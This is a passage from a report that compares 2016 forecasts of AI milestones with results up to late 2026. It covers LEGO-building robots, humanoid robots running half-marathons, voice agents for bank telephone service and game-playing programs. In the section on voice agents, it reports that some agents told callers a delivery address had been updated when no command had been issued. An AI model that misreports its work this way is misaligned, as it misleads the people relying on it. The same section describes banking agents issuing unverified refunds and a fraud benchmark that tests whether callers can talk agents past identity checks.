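| Prompt-to-Product | 14–36 LEGO bricks | Two industrial arms with LEGO-specific tools | All four designs finished, with people repairing failures | Liu and colleagues |
| BrickCraft | Seven multi-step Duplo designs | One arm with an ordinary gripper | More than 80% of steps completed on every design | Yu and colleagues |
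| BrickCraft-Duo | 4–9 steps with Duplo | Two arms with ordinary grippers | 3 to 5 successes in 5 attempts on each design | Yu and colleagues |

All three robots worked from a digital design. The two Duplo systems also had sorted bricks, and a person placed the first one.

Prompt-to-Product built a faucet, a guitar, a fish and a vessel, each on the first attempt. An older two-armed system had to start again after every failure and never finished the 29-brick fish in five tries. Prompt-to-Product instead pauses when its cameras detect a problem, waits for a person to fix it, and continues. Its first-attempt successes therefore mean that it never had to restart, but a person may have intervened several times.

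BrickCraft-Duo's results are smaller but easier to interpret, because a build counted as complete only if nobody intervened. The researchers trained the system on 790 demonstrations of single steps. It then completed nine of ten attempts at two four-step designs, but only one of 15 at three designs with eight or nine steps. People then took over at the steps where it was failing, and after the researchers retrained it on those corrections, it completed 11 of 15. Since the corrections came from the same three designs, the improvement might be smaller on a design the robot had never attempted.

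BrickCraft took 15.5 seconds per successful step. At that pace, a 1,000-piece set would take a little over four hours, so speed is not the obstacle.

### Designing a model is a separate problem

AI is much better at designing LEGO models than at building them. *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* introduced BrickGPT, a language model that turns a written description into a stable arrangement of bricks. A single copy produced a design that the Prompt-to-Product robot could build for 19% of users' prompts. When Liu and colleagues ran eight copies and kept the best result, this rose to 67%. *DailyBrick* (2026) generates the assembly instructions along with the design.

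Dai and colleagues tested how well AI models design and build with LEGO in simulation. GPT-6 Astra solved 80% of the tasks that asked for a working design, but at most 50% of the building tasks. With one control program, Claude Opus 5 solved 70% of the design tasks and none of the building tasks.

Designing a LEGO model is easier than building one, partly because software can check a design exactly. *A Compiler for LEGO Models* (Maier, 2026) reports that language models often put two bricks in the same space or leave one hanging in the air. A new open-source tool called bricky reports which bricks overlap and where, so the language model can easily correct its script and try again. A robot has to judge from camera images and force readings whether a real brick is slightly loose, and a bad correction can knock over the build. The survey item supplies the design, so only the physical work counts.

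### How far this is from "any set"

The largest of these builds had 36 bricks, under 4% of a 1,000-piece set. It used eight types of rectangular brick and LEGO-specific tools, and it needed human repairs. The longest build with ordinary grippers and no help took nine steps and used two shapes of Duplo brick. None of these real robots started with a heap of pieces and a printed manual. AI has demonstrated LEGO assembly, but it is much further from meeting this item as worded than from meeting the laundry item.

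It is less clear what a leading lab could do within a year, because nobody seems to have seriously tried the full task. Most of the work on LEGO assembly with real robots comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua, while start-ups have raised billions of dollars for robots that fold clothes. A LEGO-building robot has no obvious market, since people mostly buy the sets because they enjoy building them. In a small user study for Prompt-to-Product, participants slightly preferred to build a single model themselves but wanted the robot's help when there were several to make.

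A well-funded lab could improve a lot on these results by collecting far more than 790 demonstrations and practising in simulation on digital copies of existing sets. With no time limit, its robot could also check every joint, take faulty sections apart and rebuild them. Within a year, the robot might well be able to assemble a 100-piece set of ordinary bricks. For a 1,000-piece set, it would have to make about one-fortieth as many lasting errors per step as BrickCraft-Duo does. Assembling any set would also require handling gears, stickers and string, which none of these robots has done. The task was almost certainly not feasible in October 2024, and it very probably isn't in December 2026.

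## Outrunning the fastest humans over five kilometres

Running is the exception among the physical tasks because robots became fast enough earlier than forecast. The task in the survey is to "beat the fastest human runners" in a 5 km race through city streets "using a bipedal robot body". The combined forecast of the 28 researchers who gave dates in 2016 was a 50% chance by March 2028. In April 2026, a two-legged robot ran 21 km through Beijing at a pace no human has held for 5 km.

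Respondents to the later surveys did not anticipate this either, although their forecasts moved closer between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compared the fixed-probabilities answers from the two rounds using trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme responses, and found that the date had moved 3.5 years nearer (p = 0.036, so if opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 28). Even then, the 2023 forecast was no earlier than about 2028.

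### Two half-marathons and a track meeting

Nobody seems to have held a 5 km street race between robots and elite runners. The best evidence comes from E-Town, an industrial district in Beijing that has twice held a half-marathon for robots alongside one for people.

In the first race, in April 2025, four of the 21 robots finished within the four-hour limit, according to Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025). One fell at the starting line and another's head came off. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, came from X-Humanoid, a government-backed research institute in Beijing. It took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, fell once and used three batteries. A man with a signalling device on his back ran ahead, and the robot copied his movements rather than finding its own way. Most of the others had operators running alongside with joysticks, and a few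 were on leashes. The course included gravel, grass and nine-degree slopes, and a team could send in a backup robot if it accepted a time penalty, as TechNode (2025) reported.

A year later more than 100 teams entered. Lightning, a self-steering robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57:20 in Lisbon the month before. A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first in 48:19, but the organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). That raised its time to about 57:59. Two more self-steering Honor robots came second and third in about 51 and 53 minutes.

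The 2026 course had slopes, narrow sections and several corners of nearly 90 degrees. *Humanoid robot beats human half marathon record in China race* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 47 of 102 teams finished it. Tiangong Ultra returned and finished in about 1 hour 15 minutes without human intervention, less than half its earlier time but still slower than the best human runner that day. So in April, only one company's machines supported the claim that robots could outrun the best humans.

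*从“害羞狂奔”到1500米耐力赛，机器人一天多次刷新人类纪录* (刘, 2026) reports that one of X-Humanoid's Tiangong robots won the 1,500 metres in 2:21.64 at the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in August on an indoor track in Beijing. The winning time a year earlier was over six and a half minutes. Honor's Lightning ran 2:30.22, and both robots beat the human record of 3:26 given in *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026).

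The table converts these results to the time that 5 km would take at the same average pace.

| Runner | Race | Time | 5 km at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra | Half-marathon, April 2025 | 2:40:42 | 38:05 |
| Tiangong Ultra | Half-marathon, April 2026 | about 1:15:00 | about 17:45 |
| Jacob Kiplimo | Half-marathon, March 2026 | 57:20 | 13:35 |
| Honor Lightning, self-steering | Half-marathon, April 2026 | 50:26 | 11:57 |
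| Honor robot, remote-controlled | Half-marathon, April 2026 | 48:19 | 11:27 |
| Tiangong robot | 1,500 m indoors, August 2026 | 2:21.64 | 7:52 |

Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia set a men's 5 km road record of 12:49 in Barcelona at the end of 2021. Lightning's average pace in the half-marathon would beat that time by 52 seconds, so it would still be faster if a later runner had improved the record by a few seconds.

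Even if its pace varied, Lightning must have run at least one 5 km stretch in less than 12:49. Four stretches at 12:49 each would take 51:16, and Lightning covered four stretches plus another kilometre in 50:26. The robot may have entered the fast stretch already at full speed, but a standing start adds only a few seconds.

The 1,500 m result suggests that a robot specialised for 5 km could go much faster still. It would not finish in 7:52, the time at the 1,500 m pace, because its motors would overheat long before the end. But the Tiangong robot could take 63% longer over each kilometre than it did in the 1,500 m and still equal Aregawi's time.

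### What the wording leaves open

One of the two fastest Honor robots hit a barricade near the finish and fell, and people had to set it back on its feet. Accounts disagree about which one. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) and Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) identify it as the self-steering winner, while BroBible (2026) says it was the remote-controlled robot. The two are easy to confuse because they looked almost the same and have similar names. Jones (2026), in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, calls the winner Shandian, which is Chinese for "lightning", and the other robot Lightning. The fall hardly matters for the 5 km item, since it came in the last stretch of a race more than four times as long.

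Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Scientific American that the race was "just a stupid publicity stunt". The robots had a map of the route in advance and support crews behind them. Barriers separated them from the human runners on the same route, so the race did not show that they would be safe near people.

The item asks for a race, so these points, though true, are a weaker objection than they would be if it asked for a robot that could run on ordinary streets. When people race through a city, the organisers close the streets and mark the course, and the elite runners have often studied it beforehand. A shared course would be a harder test, though perhaps not by much for a robot that starts at the front and is faster than everyone behind it. The fastest humans, including Kiplimo, did not run in E-Town, where the man who won the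 human race took 1:07:47, but it is hard to see how their presence would have changed the result.

Robots can therefore do the task as worded, apart from the formality of staging the race, but they are not reliable. More than half of the teams failed to finish in April, and several robots dropped out of the 1,500 m final in August. These races also did not test whether a robot could keep up its pace on streets that nobody had mapped for it. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, compared the self-steering in Beijing to a car that can follow its lane, which is real autonomy but only for that one job.

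The task met the survey's definition of "feasible" before the race took place. The Next Web reports that Honor took one year from the start of development to the marathon. If so, a well-resourced lab could have done it from about April 2025, when the best robot in Beijing still stumbled and had to follow a man with a signalling device. That is almost three years before the 2016 forecast's even-odds date and a year and a half after the 2023 survey.

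### How a robot learns to run

Fern thinks the teams probably trained robots like Lightning in much the same way as Cassie, a pair of robotic legs that Fern helped to build. Cassie ran 5 km outdoors in 2021 and fell twice, according to ZME Science. Jonathan Hurst, who co-created Cassie, believes this was the first time a two-legged robot had run outdoors with a gait learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error to collect more reward.

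The trial and error takes place in a physics simulation, where a neural network controls a virtual copy of the robot. Many times a second, the network receives the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the required speed, and sends each motor a new target. At first its outputs are more or less random, and the virtual robot falls over at once. The training program gives points for moving at the right speed and staying upright, and deducts them for wasted effort. It then adjusts the network to make movements that led to higher totals more likely. Thousands of copies can run at the same time, and a fall damages no hardware. Engineers usually also vary the virtual robot's weight, the grip of the ground and the strength of the motors, so that the network learns a gait that still works when the real machine differs a little from the model.

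This process can produce movements that nobody planned. Tiangong Omni, a smaller X-Humanoid robot, won a 400 m final in August with its body pitched forward and its hands near its face. Han Gang, who works on motion control at X-Humanoid, said in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that the team started with a human-style arm swing. But fast arm swings heat the shoulder joints and use energy, and over many rounds of practice the robot settled into a posture that reduced both.

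A simplified reward shows how that can happen. Suppose the score at each moment is

r = v − 0.5P

where v is the speed in metres per second and P is the power in kilowatts. With invented numbers, a human-style arm swing might give 9.0 m/s for 4 kW, which scores 7.0. Holding the arms near the face might give 8.8 m/s for 3 kW, which scores 7.3. The second gait is slightly slower but scores higher, so training moves towards it, however odd it looks.

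Separate navigation software works out the robot's position and directs its turns, so the running network doesn't need information about the route. In the half-marathon, teams used satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. On the track in 2025, many robots followed the painted lane lines. By 2026 the Tiangong robots were locating themselves on a map instead, according to 刘, and could hold their lane at much higher speeds. An operator gave the start command, and in all the races without obstacles the robots then had to run by themselves.

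### Why legs came before hands

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry about six years before outrunning the best humans, but the running came first. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that people are biased towards thinking a record half-marathon is harder than folding clothes. The survey suggests that AI researchers shared this bias.

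Running suits this kind of training because it repeats the same movement thousands of times. A robot can correct a slightly bad stride with the next one, but when it folds a shirt, a crooked first fold remains. Sun and colleagues describe how a Tiangong robot in the 400 m final for larger robots tripped over a rival lying on the track, regained its balance within seconds and still won in 38.15 seconds. A running robot's own sensors also provide most of the information it needs to stay upright, and stiff legs on hard ground are fairly easy to simulate. Crumpled cloth is much harder to measure or simulate.

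Scoring is easier too, because a simulator can measure the robot's speed and detect falls without a person watching. The robot can therefore practise for as long as the computers are running. Physical Intelligence's laundry robots, by contrast, needed a person to judge each attempt.

These advantages explain why the method works for running, but they all existed in 2021, so they can't explain the drop from 2 hours 40 minutes to 50 minutes. Fern sees no scientific advance behind the 2026 times and credits "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". The main obstacle was heat. Motors that can power a sprint for a few seconds overheat over a long run, and 刘 reports Han's explanation that a robot that leans safely into its first bend may be unable to do so three or four laps later, when its joints are hot. One supplier told Xu and colleagues that a robot's cooling system has to remove more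 than 2,000 watts of heat, roughly the output of an electric room heater. Honor adapted liquid cooling from its phones, using two small pumps to push up to six litres of water a minute past the joint motors, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026).

Honor also designed its robot's whole body for running, with legs about 95 cm long and joints that have a peak torque of 400 newton-metres. Ding points out that the fastest machines have big motors at the hips and knees but very light shins and feet, because heavier feet waste more energy with every landing. According to Live Science, the run is evidence that batteries can now power a robot at full effort for over 50 minutes.

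Designers gained some of the speed by leaving things out. The arms on the fastest robots are just big enough to balance the legs, and Honor's winner had simple blades instead of hands. The race item allows this because it requires only a two-legged body, but a robot built that way could not pick up a shirt.

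## Serving bank customers by telephone as well as a human

The telephone banking task is to match human operators at serving callers, and to annoy those callers no more than a person would. The work includes "many one-off tasks", for example helping someone to get a new card or explaining part of the bank's website. In 2016, the combined forecast of 31 researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing this by August 2024. Respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 90% gave a median of ten years, which ended in mid-2026. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI could not yet do it.

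This task doesn't require a physical robot. AI systems can now converse fluently, so most of the remaining difficulty is in handling the bank's records correctly during the call.

### What a call involves

When a customer calls from a noisy street to report a lost wallet, the operator has to hear the customer's name over the traffic, check that the caller is the account holder, and find the right cards. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which the customer asks the bank to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the card's recent transactions require the operator to cancel it instead. In another, the customer finds one of three missing cards in a jacket pocket after the operator has frozen them all.

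The operator has to recognise requests that fit no script or go beyond what the operator is allowed to do, and pass those calls to a colleague. Transferring a call too early wastes the caller's time, and transferring it too late can cost the caller money.

### How voice agents work

A voice agent is software that talks with a caller and acts on the caller's requests. The older design is a chain of three programs. The first transcribes the caller's speech, the second, a language model, writes a reply, and the third, a speech synthesiser, reads the reply aloud. (Transcription and reading aloud are separate survey items.) To look something up or change a record, the language model writes a command, such as one to freeze a card, and the bank's software runs it and returns the result. The bank decides which of these commands, called tools, the agent can use.

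The chain adds delay, and the transcript loses the caller's tone, emotion and background sounds, as 吕 explains in *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐* (2026). A speech-to-speech model avoids this by taking in and producing sound directly. Some can also listen while speaking, so they can respond when a caller interrupts.

But a model that reasons before replying keeps the caller waiting longer. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 takes 1.12 seconds to produce audio at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.33 seconds at a high setting, while live conversation works best with delays under half a second. The extra reasoning raises its score on a test of spoken reasoning questions from 71.8% to 96.6%.

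In OpenAI's newer GPT-Live-1, one model keeps the conversation going and hands harder reasoning and actions to another, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. The next version, GPT-Live-1.1, became available to developers on 19 November 2026 for uses including customer-service lines, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). The caller may still have to wait for the answer, but human operators also make callers wait while they check something.

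### Bank requests in writing

The closest published test to the work of a bank operator uses text. It belongs to the τ-bench family of customer-service tests, which comes from Princeton researchers and Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents. Shi and colleagues created a fictional bank with 698 internal documents and 97 customer requests, some of them for replacement cards. A language model plays the customer. The agent has to search the documents for the bank's rules and for many of the tools it needs, including 51 that appear nowhere else. An average request requires about 19 documents and 9 or 10 tool calls. A program grades the agent only on whether the bank's final database matches the correct result.

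In March 2026 the best agent succeeded on 25.5% of attempts. Even when the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the problem. One customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, at a bank that rejects any increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. Others issued refunds because the customer claimed the bank had approved them, when the records showed the disputes were still under review.

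A single attempt doesn't show whether a bank could rely on the agent for that kind of request. The τ-bench tests therefore also report pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds at a task on all of k independent attempts. If p₁, p₂, … pₘ are its chances of success on m tasks, the average is

pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + pₘᵏ) / m

Two agents that both succeed on half of all attempts can differ widely in pass^4, the average chance of completing a task on all four of four attempts. If the first always completes the same half of the tasks and never the others, its pass^4 is 50%. If the second has an even chance on every task, its pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A bank could give the first agent the calls it handles well and send the rest to people, but any call given to the second might go wrong.

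When agents had to find the documents themselves, the best pass^4 that Shi and colleagues measured was 13.4%, or 13 of the 97 tasks. The same agent succeeded on 24.7% of single attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass^4 would have been only 0.4%, so it was more like the first imaginary agent. More than half of its successes came from the 13 tasks it always completed.

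The best single-attempt score has since doubled. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking on this test, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, and two other models are within a percentage point of it. The ranking covers only single attempts, so it is unclear how many of the tasks these models complete every time.

There is also no human score for comparison. Reviewers worked through every task by hand to confirm it had a solution, but nobody seems to have measured how often a trained operator would succeed on a call with a customer.

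### Adding the telephone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 tasks from shops, airlines and telephone companies. A simulated caller speaks to the agent over a compressed phone line. In the realistic version, callers have various accents, dogs bark, parts of the signal drop out, and callers sometimes interrupt, cough or say "hold on" to someone else. Grading again depends mainly on the final state of the database.

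GPT-5 completed 85% of these tasks in writing. The voice agents did much worse, even on a clean line.

| Voice agent | Tasks completed, clean line | Tasks completed, realistic line | Caller's turns it interrupted | Coughs, murmurs and asides it correctly ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 84% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 14% | 6% |
| Google | 31% | 26% | 21% | 54% |

The most common obstacle was the identity check. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, and could then do nothing else to help. Accents alone cut the xAI agent's success on shop tasks from 48% to 30%, though they barely affected Google's. Agents also made errors unrelated to hearing, such as telling a caller that a delivery address had been updated when the agent had not issued any command.

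Voice agents improved quickly after that. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it answers. The 67% may be too high, because the same model scored 52.1% when Artificial Analysis ran the test, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. Its successor scored 56.5%, according to Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Hits #1*.

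The tests have flaws that can make agents look worse than they are. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench lists faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Barres, who helped create the tests, lists task corrections among the changes in the March 2026 release. But faulty tasks can't explain why agents do worse by voice than in writing, since the tasks are the same in both.

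None of these voice tasks involve a bank. Sierra's figures imply that the best voice agent succeeded about 79% as often as the best text agents. If the same ratio held for bank requests, the 51% score would fall to about 40%. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that the less routine calls are still hard.

The survey's website example is also difficult because the agent has to guide the customer instead of doing the job itself. *DuplexWorld* (2026) reports that in an earlier τ-bench test, success fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to do this.

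### Simple errands and annoyed callers

Agents do far better on simple errands. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, people talk live with voice agents about tasks like booking a dental appointment or ordering a takeaway, without knowing which model they are talking to. xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7% of its tasks, and ElevenLabs' agent, which uses the older three-program chain, completed 90.5%.

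The agents people liked best did not complete the most tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest preference rating, 1,046 points, but completed only 74.6% of its tasks. The Grok agent had 908 points, a gap that on the usual chess-style scale means people would prefer the Google agent in about 69% of direct comparisons. Speed may be part of the reason, since Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the Google model responding in just 0.96 seconds.

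The survey item requires an agent that is both competent and tolerable, and these rankings compare AI agents only with one another. A human operator would presumably not interrupt callers in 84% of their turns. But an AI agent can answer immediately at any hour, and many people find twenty minutes on hold more annoying than a clumsy voice. The item's wording doesn't specify whether waiting time counts as part of the service. If it does, AI has a large advantage on tolerability.

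### What banks have done, and what they allow

In the best-known case of a bank replacing telephone staff with AI, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, also began recruiting customer-service staff again that year, after its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna's AI assistant, however, worked mainly by text chat.

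Neither case compares an AI agent with an operator on the same calls. The Australian bank misjudged how many staff it needed, which can happen even if the bot handles simple calls well. Banks have also kept investing in AI agents. BMO, a Canadian bank, promoted agents that service customers' cards when it announced its results on 2 December 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026). The most useful evidence would be a bank's own figures comparing its AI with its staff on similar calls, both in how many calls they resolve and in how satisfied the callers are, but no bank seems to have published these.

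Banks also have reasons to limit what an agent can do, even if it is good enough to do more. *FraudBench* (2026), a test of banking agents against fraudsters, treats the identity check as the most important safeguard, because someone who passes it with stolen details can then change a PIN or move money. In the United States, a customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days is normally liable for at most $50, so the bank bears most of the loss. A bank might therefore let its agent freeze cards but not make transfers.

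A bank's refusal to give an agent a tool does not count against the forecast, because the survey tells respondents to ignore such choices. But if the bank refuses because callers can talk the agent into skipping a check, that weakness does count. Fraudsters also deceive human operators, so the fair test is whether they deceive the agent more often.

### How close this is to a human operator

The argument that AI has reached this milestone rests on routine calls. Ordering a replacement card is not much harder than booking a dentist, and the best voice agent completes about 95% of such errands. The harder bank test is also a little unfair, because it puts a general-purpose model in an unfamiliar bank with hundreds of documents and no training, while new human operators usually get weeks of training before they take calls alone.

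But the item includes "many one-off tasks", and people often call a bank because their problem is unusual. Even in writing, the best models fail almost half of the harder bank requests. Nearly every bank call also requires an identity check, which was the most common obstacle for voice agents in τ-Voice. The top scorers on that test fail between a third and a half of the calls, and others fail more than half. A human operator who failed that often would probably lose the job. AI can provide telephone service and may match human operators on the simplest calls, but it has not met this item as worded.

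The task very probably wasn't feasible in August 2024, because a lab starting then would have needed to finish a suitable agent by August 2025, when the best voice agent in Sierra's test scored 30%. A lab that started in December 2026 would more likely than not succeed, given how much scores have risen in a single year. It could begin with much better models, pair a fast speaking model with a slower one that reasons, and spend months training both on one bank's rules and recorded calls.

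## Computer games, from Angry Birds to games never seen before

For several of the surveys' game tasks, the last good evidence dates from around 2020, whereas researchers test telephone agents every few months. Large labs spent heavily on games in the late 2010s and then moved on to language models. So if no machine has succeeded at a game task, it isn't obvious whether AI can't do it or nobody has tested it recently.

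Eight of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey involve playing games or explaining moves. In February 2023 Levermore counted two of the eight, poker and explaining moves, as met, and judged that AI had progressed more slowly in games and robotics than the researchers had predicted. Seven of the eight are due or nearly due, and their current status is as follows.

| Task | 50% date, 2016 survey | Latest direct evidence | Standing in December 2026 |
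|---|---|---|---|
| New Angry Birds levels | June 2019 | 2022 | Well behind good human players at last report |
| World Series of Poker | January 2020 | 2019 | Met |
| StarCraft 2 from video | June 2022 | 2019 | Wins against top players, but not from video |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | January 2023 | None at 20 minutes | Untested |
| All Atari games | March 2025 | 2020 | Met on the 57 standard games, untested on the rest |
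| Explain a machine's moves | August 2026 | Informal only | Probably met as worded |
| Any new game within 10 minutes | October 2028 | 2026 | Met on small turn-based puzzles, not shown on other games |

### Angry Birds

Researchers expected Angry Birds to be the first of the survey's 32 tasks that AI would achieve. In the game, the player fires birds from a slingshot at towers of blocks to kill the pigs inside. The task is to play new levels "better than the best human players", which is also the goal of AIBIRDS, a contest for game-playing programs that began in 2012.

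*The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest for programs that play Angry Birds. Each program receives screenshots of the game and sends back the angle and speed of each shot, and when to trigger the bird's special ability. It has 30 minutes to solve eight levels that no entrant has seen before, and can replay them any number of times within that limit.

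A child can learn Angry Birds in minutes, but a program can't search ahead as it would in chess, because it isn't given the weight or slipperiness of the blocks and has endlessly many angles to choose from. IHSEV, the French program that came second in 2017, rebuilt each level in its own physics simulator and tried many shots there. The copy was never exact, though, and a small error in a block's position can change which way a tower falls.

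After the main contest, the four best programs play against people attending the conference, with ten minutes for four new levels. Sebastian Rudolph had the top human score in 2017, and TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* reported that humans remained undefeated. Neural networks did worse than hand-written strategies. *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (2019) describes DQ-Birds, the most successful neural program up to 2018. In the 2018 quarter-final, it solved three of the eight levels and scored less than half as many points as the leader.

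In July 2019, just after the survey's 50% date, the organisers asked in a journal editorial, *AI meets Angry Birds* (Renz, Ge and colleagues, 2019), whether this could be the year that AI passed humans. It apparently wasn't, since a December 2022 blog post, *Angry AI Birds*, quotes the contest's website as saying of the best programs that "none of them comes close to good human players". The website's text may be older than the post, but Levermore reached the same conclusion two months later.

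Nobody seems to have published a match between people and programs since then, or tried the newest general models on new levels. The known entrants were mostly university teams, so their failures are only weak evidence about what the richest labs could have done. A lab today could very probably succeed within a year by using a clone of the game, generating as many levels as it wanted, and training a network on millions of shots, much as Honor's competitors train running robots. But AI has not met the task as worded, more than seven years after its even-odds date.

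### Poker

The World Series of Poker is an annual series of tournaments in Las Vegas. Its main event draws thousands of players, and luck matters so much that even the best usually lose. Playing "well enough to win" must therefore mean playing as well as the people who win.

Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, reached that level by July 2019, six months before the 50% date. It played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the type of poker played in the main event, against five professionals at a time, all of whom had won at least a million dollars at the game. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. Its lead was about twice the standard error, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

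The program learned by playing against copies of itself. After a hand, it estimated how much more it would have won with each other action, and added the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. The next time it was in a similar situation, it chose action a with probability

p(a) = R(a) / (sum of all positive regrets)

where R(a) is the action's regret, and it avoided actions with negative regret. If calling has a regret of 30 chips, folding 10 and raising −20, the program calls 75% of the time and folds 25%. With enough hands, this produces a mixture of bluffs and cautious play that opponents find hard to exploit. The training took eight days on a single 64-core server.

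A tournament differs somewhat from this experiment. Pluribus started every hand with 100 big blinds, whereas tournament players' stacks grow and shrink while the compulsory bets rise. A well-funded lab could surely have adapted the program within the year the survey allows. The researchers kept the code private, partly to protect online poker, and moved on to other games, with little left to prove in this one.

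### StarCraft 2

In StarCraft 2, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each can see only what is within sight of their own units. The survey task is to beat the best human players at least half the time, though the description in the 2016 paper by Grace and colleagues breaks off at "at least 50", probably because of a stray percent sign. In the later surveys, Grace and colleagues label the task "Top Starcraft play via video of screen", and AI has not yet met the condition of playing from video of the screen.

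DeepMind's AlphaStar came close in 2019. It first imitated human games and then played against a league of versions of itself, some of which played the equivalent of 200 years. The first public version beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none, but it could see everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. DeepMind then trained a version that also had to use a camera. MaNa beat it in a live game by flying two units in and out of the program's base, because it kept turning its whole army around to chase them.

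By October a stronger version of AlphaStar, with a camera view and limits on how fast it could act, ranked above 99.8% of the players on the game's official ladder. A few days later, it won most of the games in an informal series against Serral, the 2018 world champion, who was not using his own keyboard and mouse.

The game's software gave all these versions of AlphaStar a list of the units in view, with their types, positions and health, instead of having them read the screen. A human player has to read all this from a crowded moving picture. DeepMind stopped playing AlphaStar against people after 2019, and no AI working from video seems to have beaten the top players since.

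Strategy was probably harder than reading the screen. The game can generate unlimited screenshots with exact lists of their contents, which are ideal for training a network to do the reading. DeepMind could probably have added this ability within a year if it had wanted to, which would make the task feasible before its 50% date of June 2022. But this is an inference from a related success, and the task itself remains untested.

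### All Atari games

AI researchers have long used games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, to test learning programs. One task in the survey is to outperform professional game testers on all of these games without game-specific knowledge. DeepMind's Agent57 did this on the 57 games of the standard test in March 2020, five years before the date by which researchers had forecast a 50% chance of success.

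Earlier programs had failed at games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which random movements almost never lead to the first reward. Agent57 received extra points for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it learned for each game how much to explore and how much weight to give later rewards.

Publishers released several hundred games for the console, and nobody seems to have tested a program on all of them. Agent57 used one method for all 57 games it played, so it would probably do well on most of the others. It might not do well on every one, since the last few of the 57 took by far the most practice. The task was still very probably feasible by 2025, because the item doesn't require a program to match the human records, which are far above the tester's scores in many games.

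After 2020 researchers had little reason to add more games. They worked instead on the enormous amount of practice that Agent57 needed.

### Learning an Atari game in 20 minutes

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. A person who plays well after ten minutes is more sample-efficient than a program that needs ten years of play, even if the program finishes its ten years overnight on fast computers.

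Respondents to the 2016 survey forecast when AI would beat novices at half of all Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice, again with no game-specific knowledge. They were told that DeepMind's original deep Q-network beat professional testers on 47% of games but needed hundreds of hours of play. The main results compare as follows, with practice converted to the time a person would need to play as many frames.

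| Program | Practice on each game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, 2015 | 39 days | Beat professional testers on 47% of games |
| Agent57, 2020 | up to 41 years | Beat a professional tester on all 57 games |
| MEME, DeepMind, 2022 | up to 75 days | Beat a professional tester on all 57 games |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | 1.9 hours | Beat a professional tester on at least half of 26 games |
| *Survey item* | *20 minutes* | *Beat novices on half of all games* |

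EfficientZero's result comes from a test called Atari 100k, which gives a program 100,000 decisions in each game. Each decision lasts four frames and the console shows 60 frames a second, so the limit is 100,000 × 4 / 60 ≈ 6,700 seconds, or slightly less than two hours. The score for a game is

s = (A − R) / (H − R)

where A is the program's score, R is the score from random play and H is the tester's score after about two hours of practice. If random play earns 200 points, the tester 4,200 and the program 3,200, then s is 75%. EfficientZero reached a median of 109% over the 26 games, and a 2024 successor reached 129%.

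These programs learn more from each second of play. EfficientZero learns a model of the game that predicts, for each possible action, the reward and a compressed description of what comes next. Before it moves, it tries out sequences of actions inside the model, which uses no game time. It also learns from the same recorded play many times.

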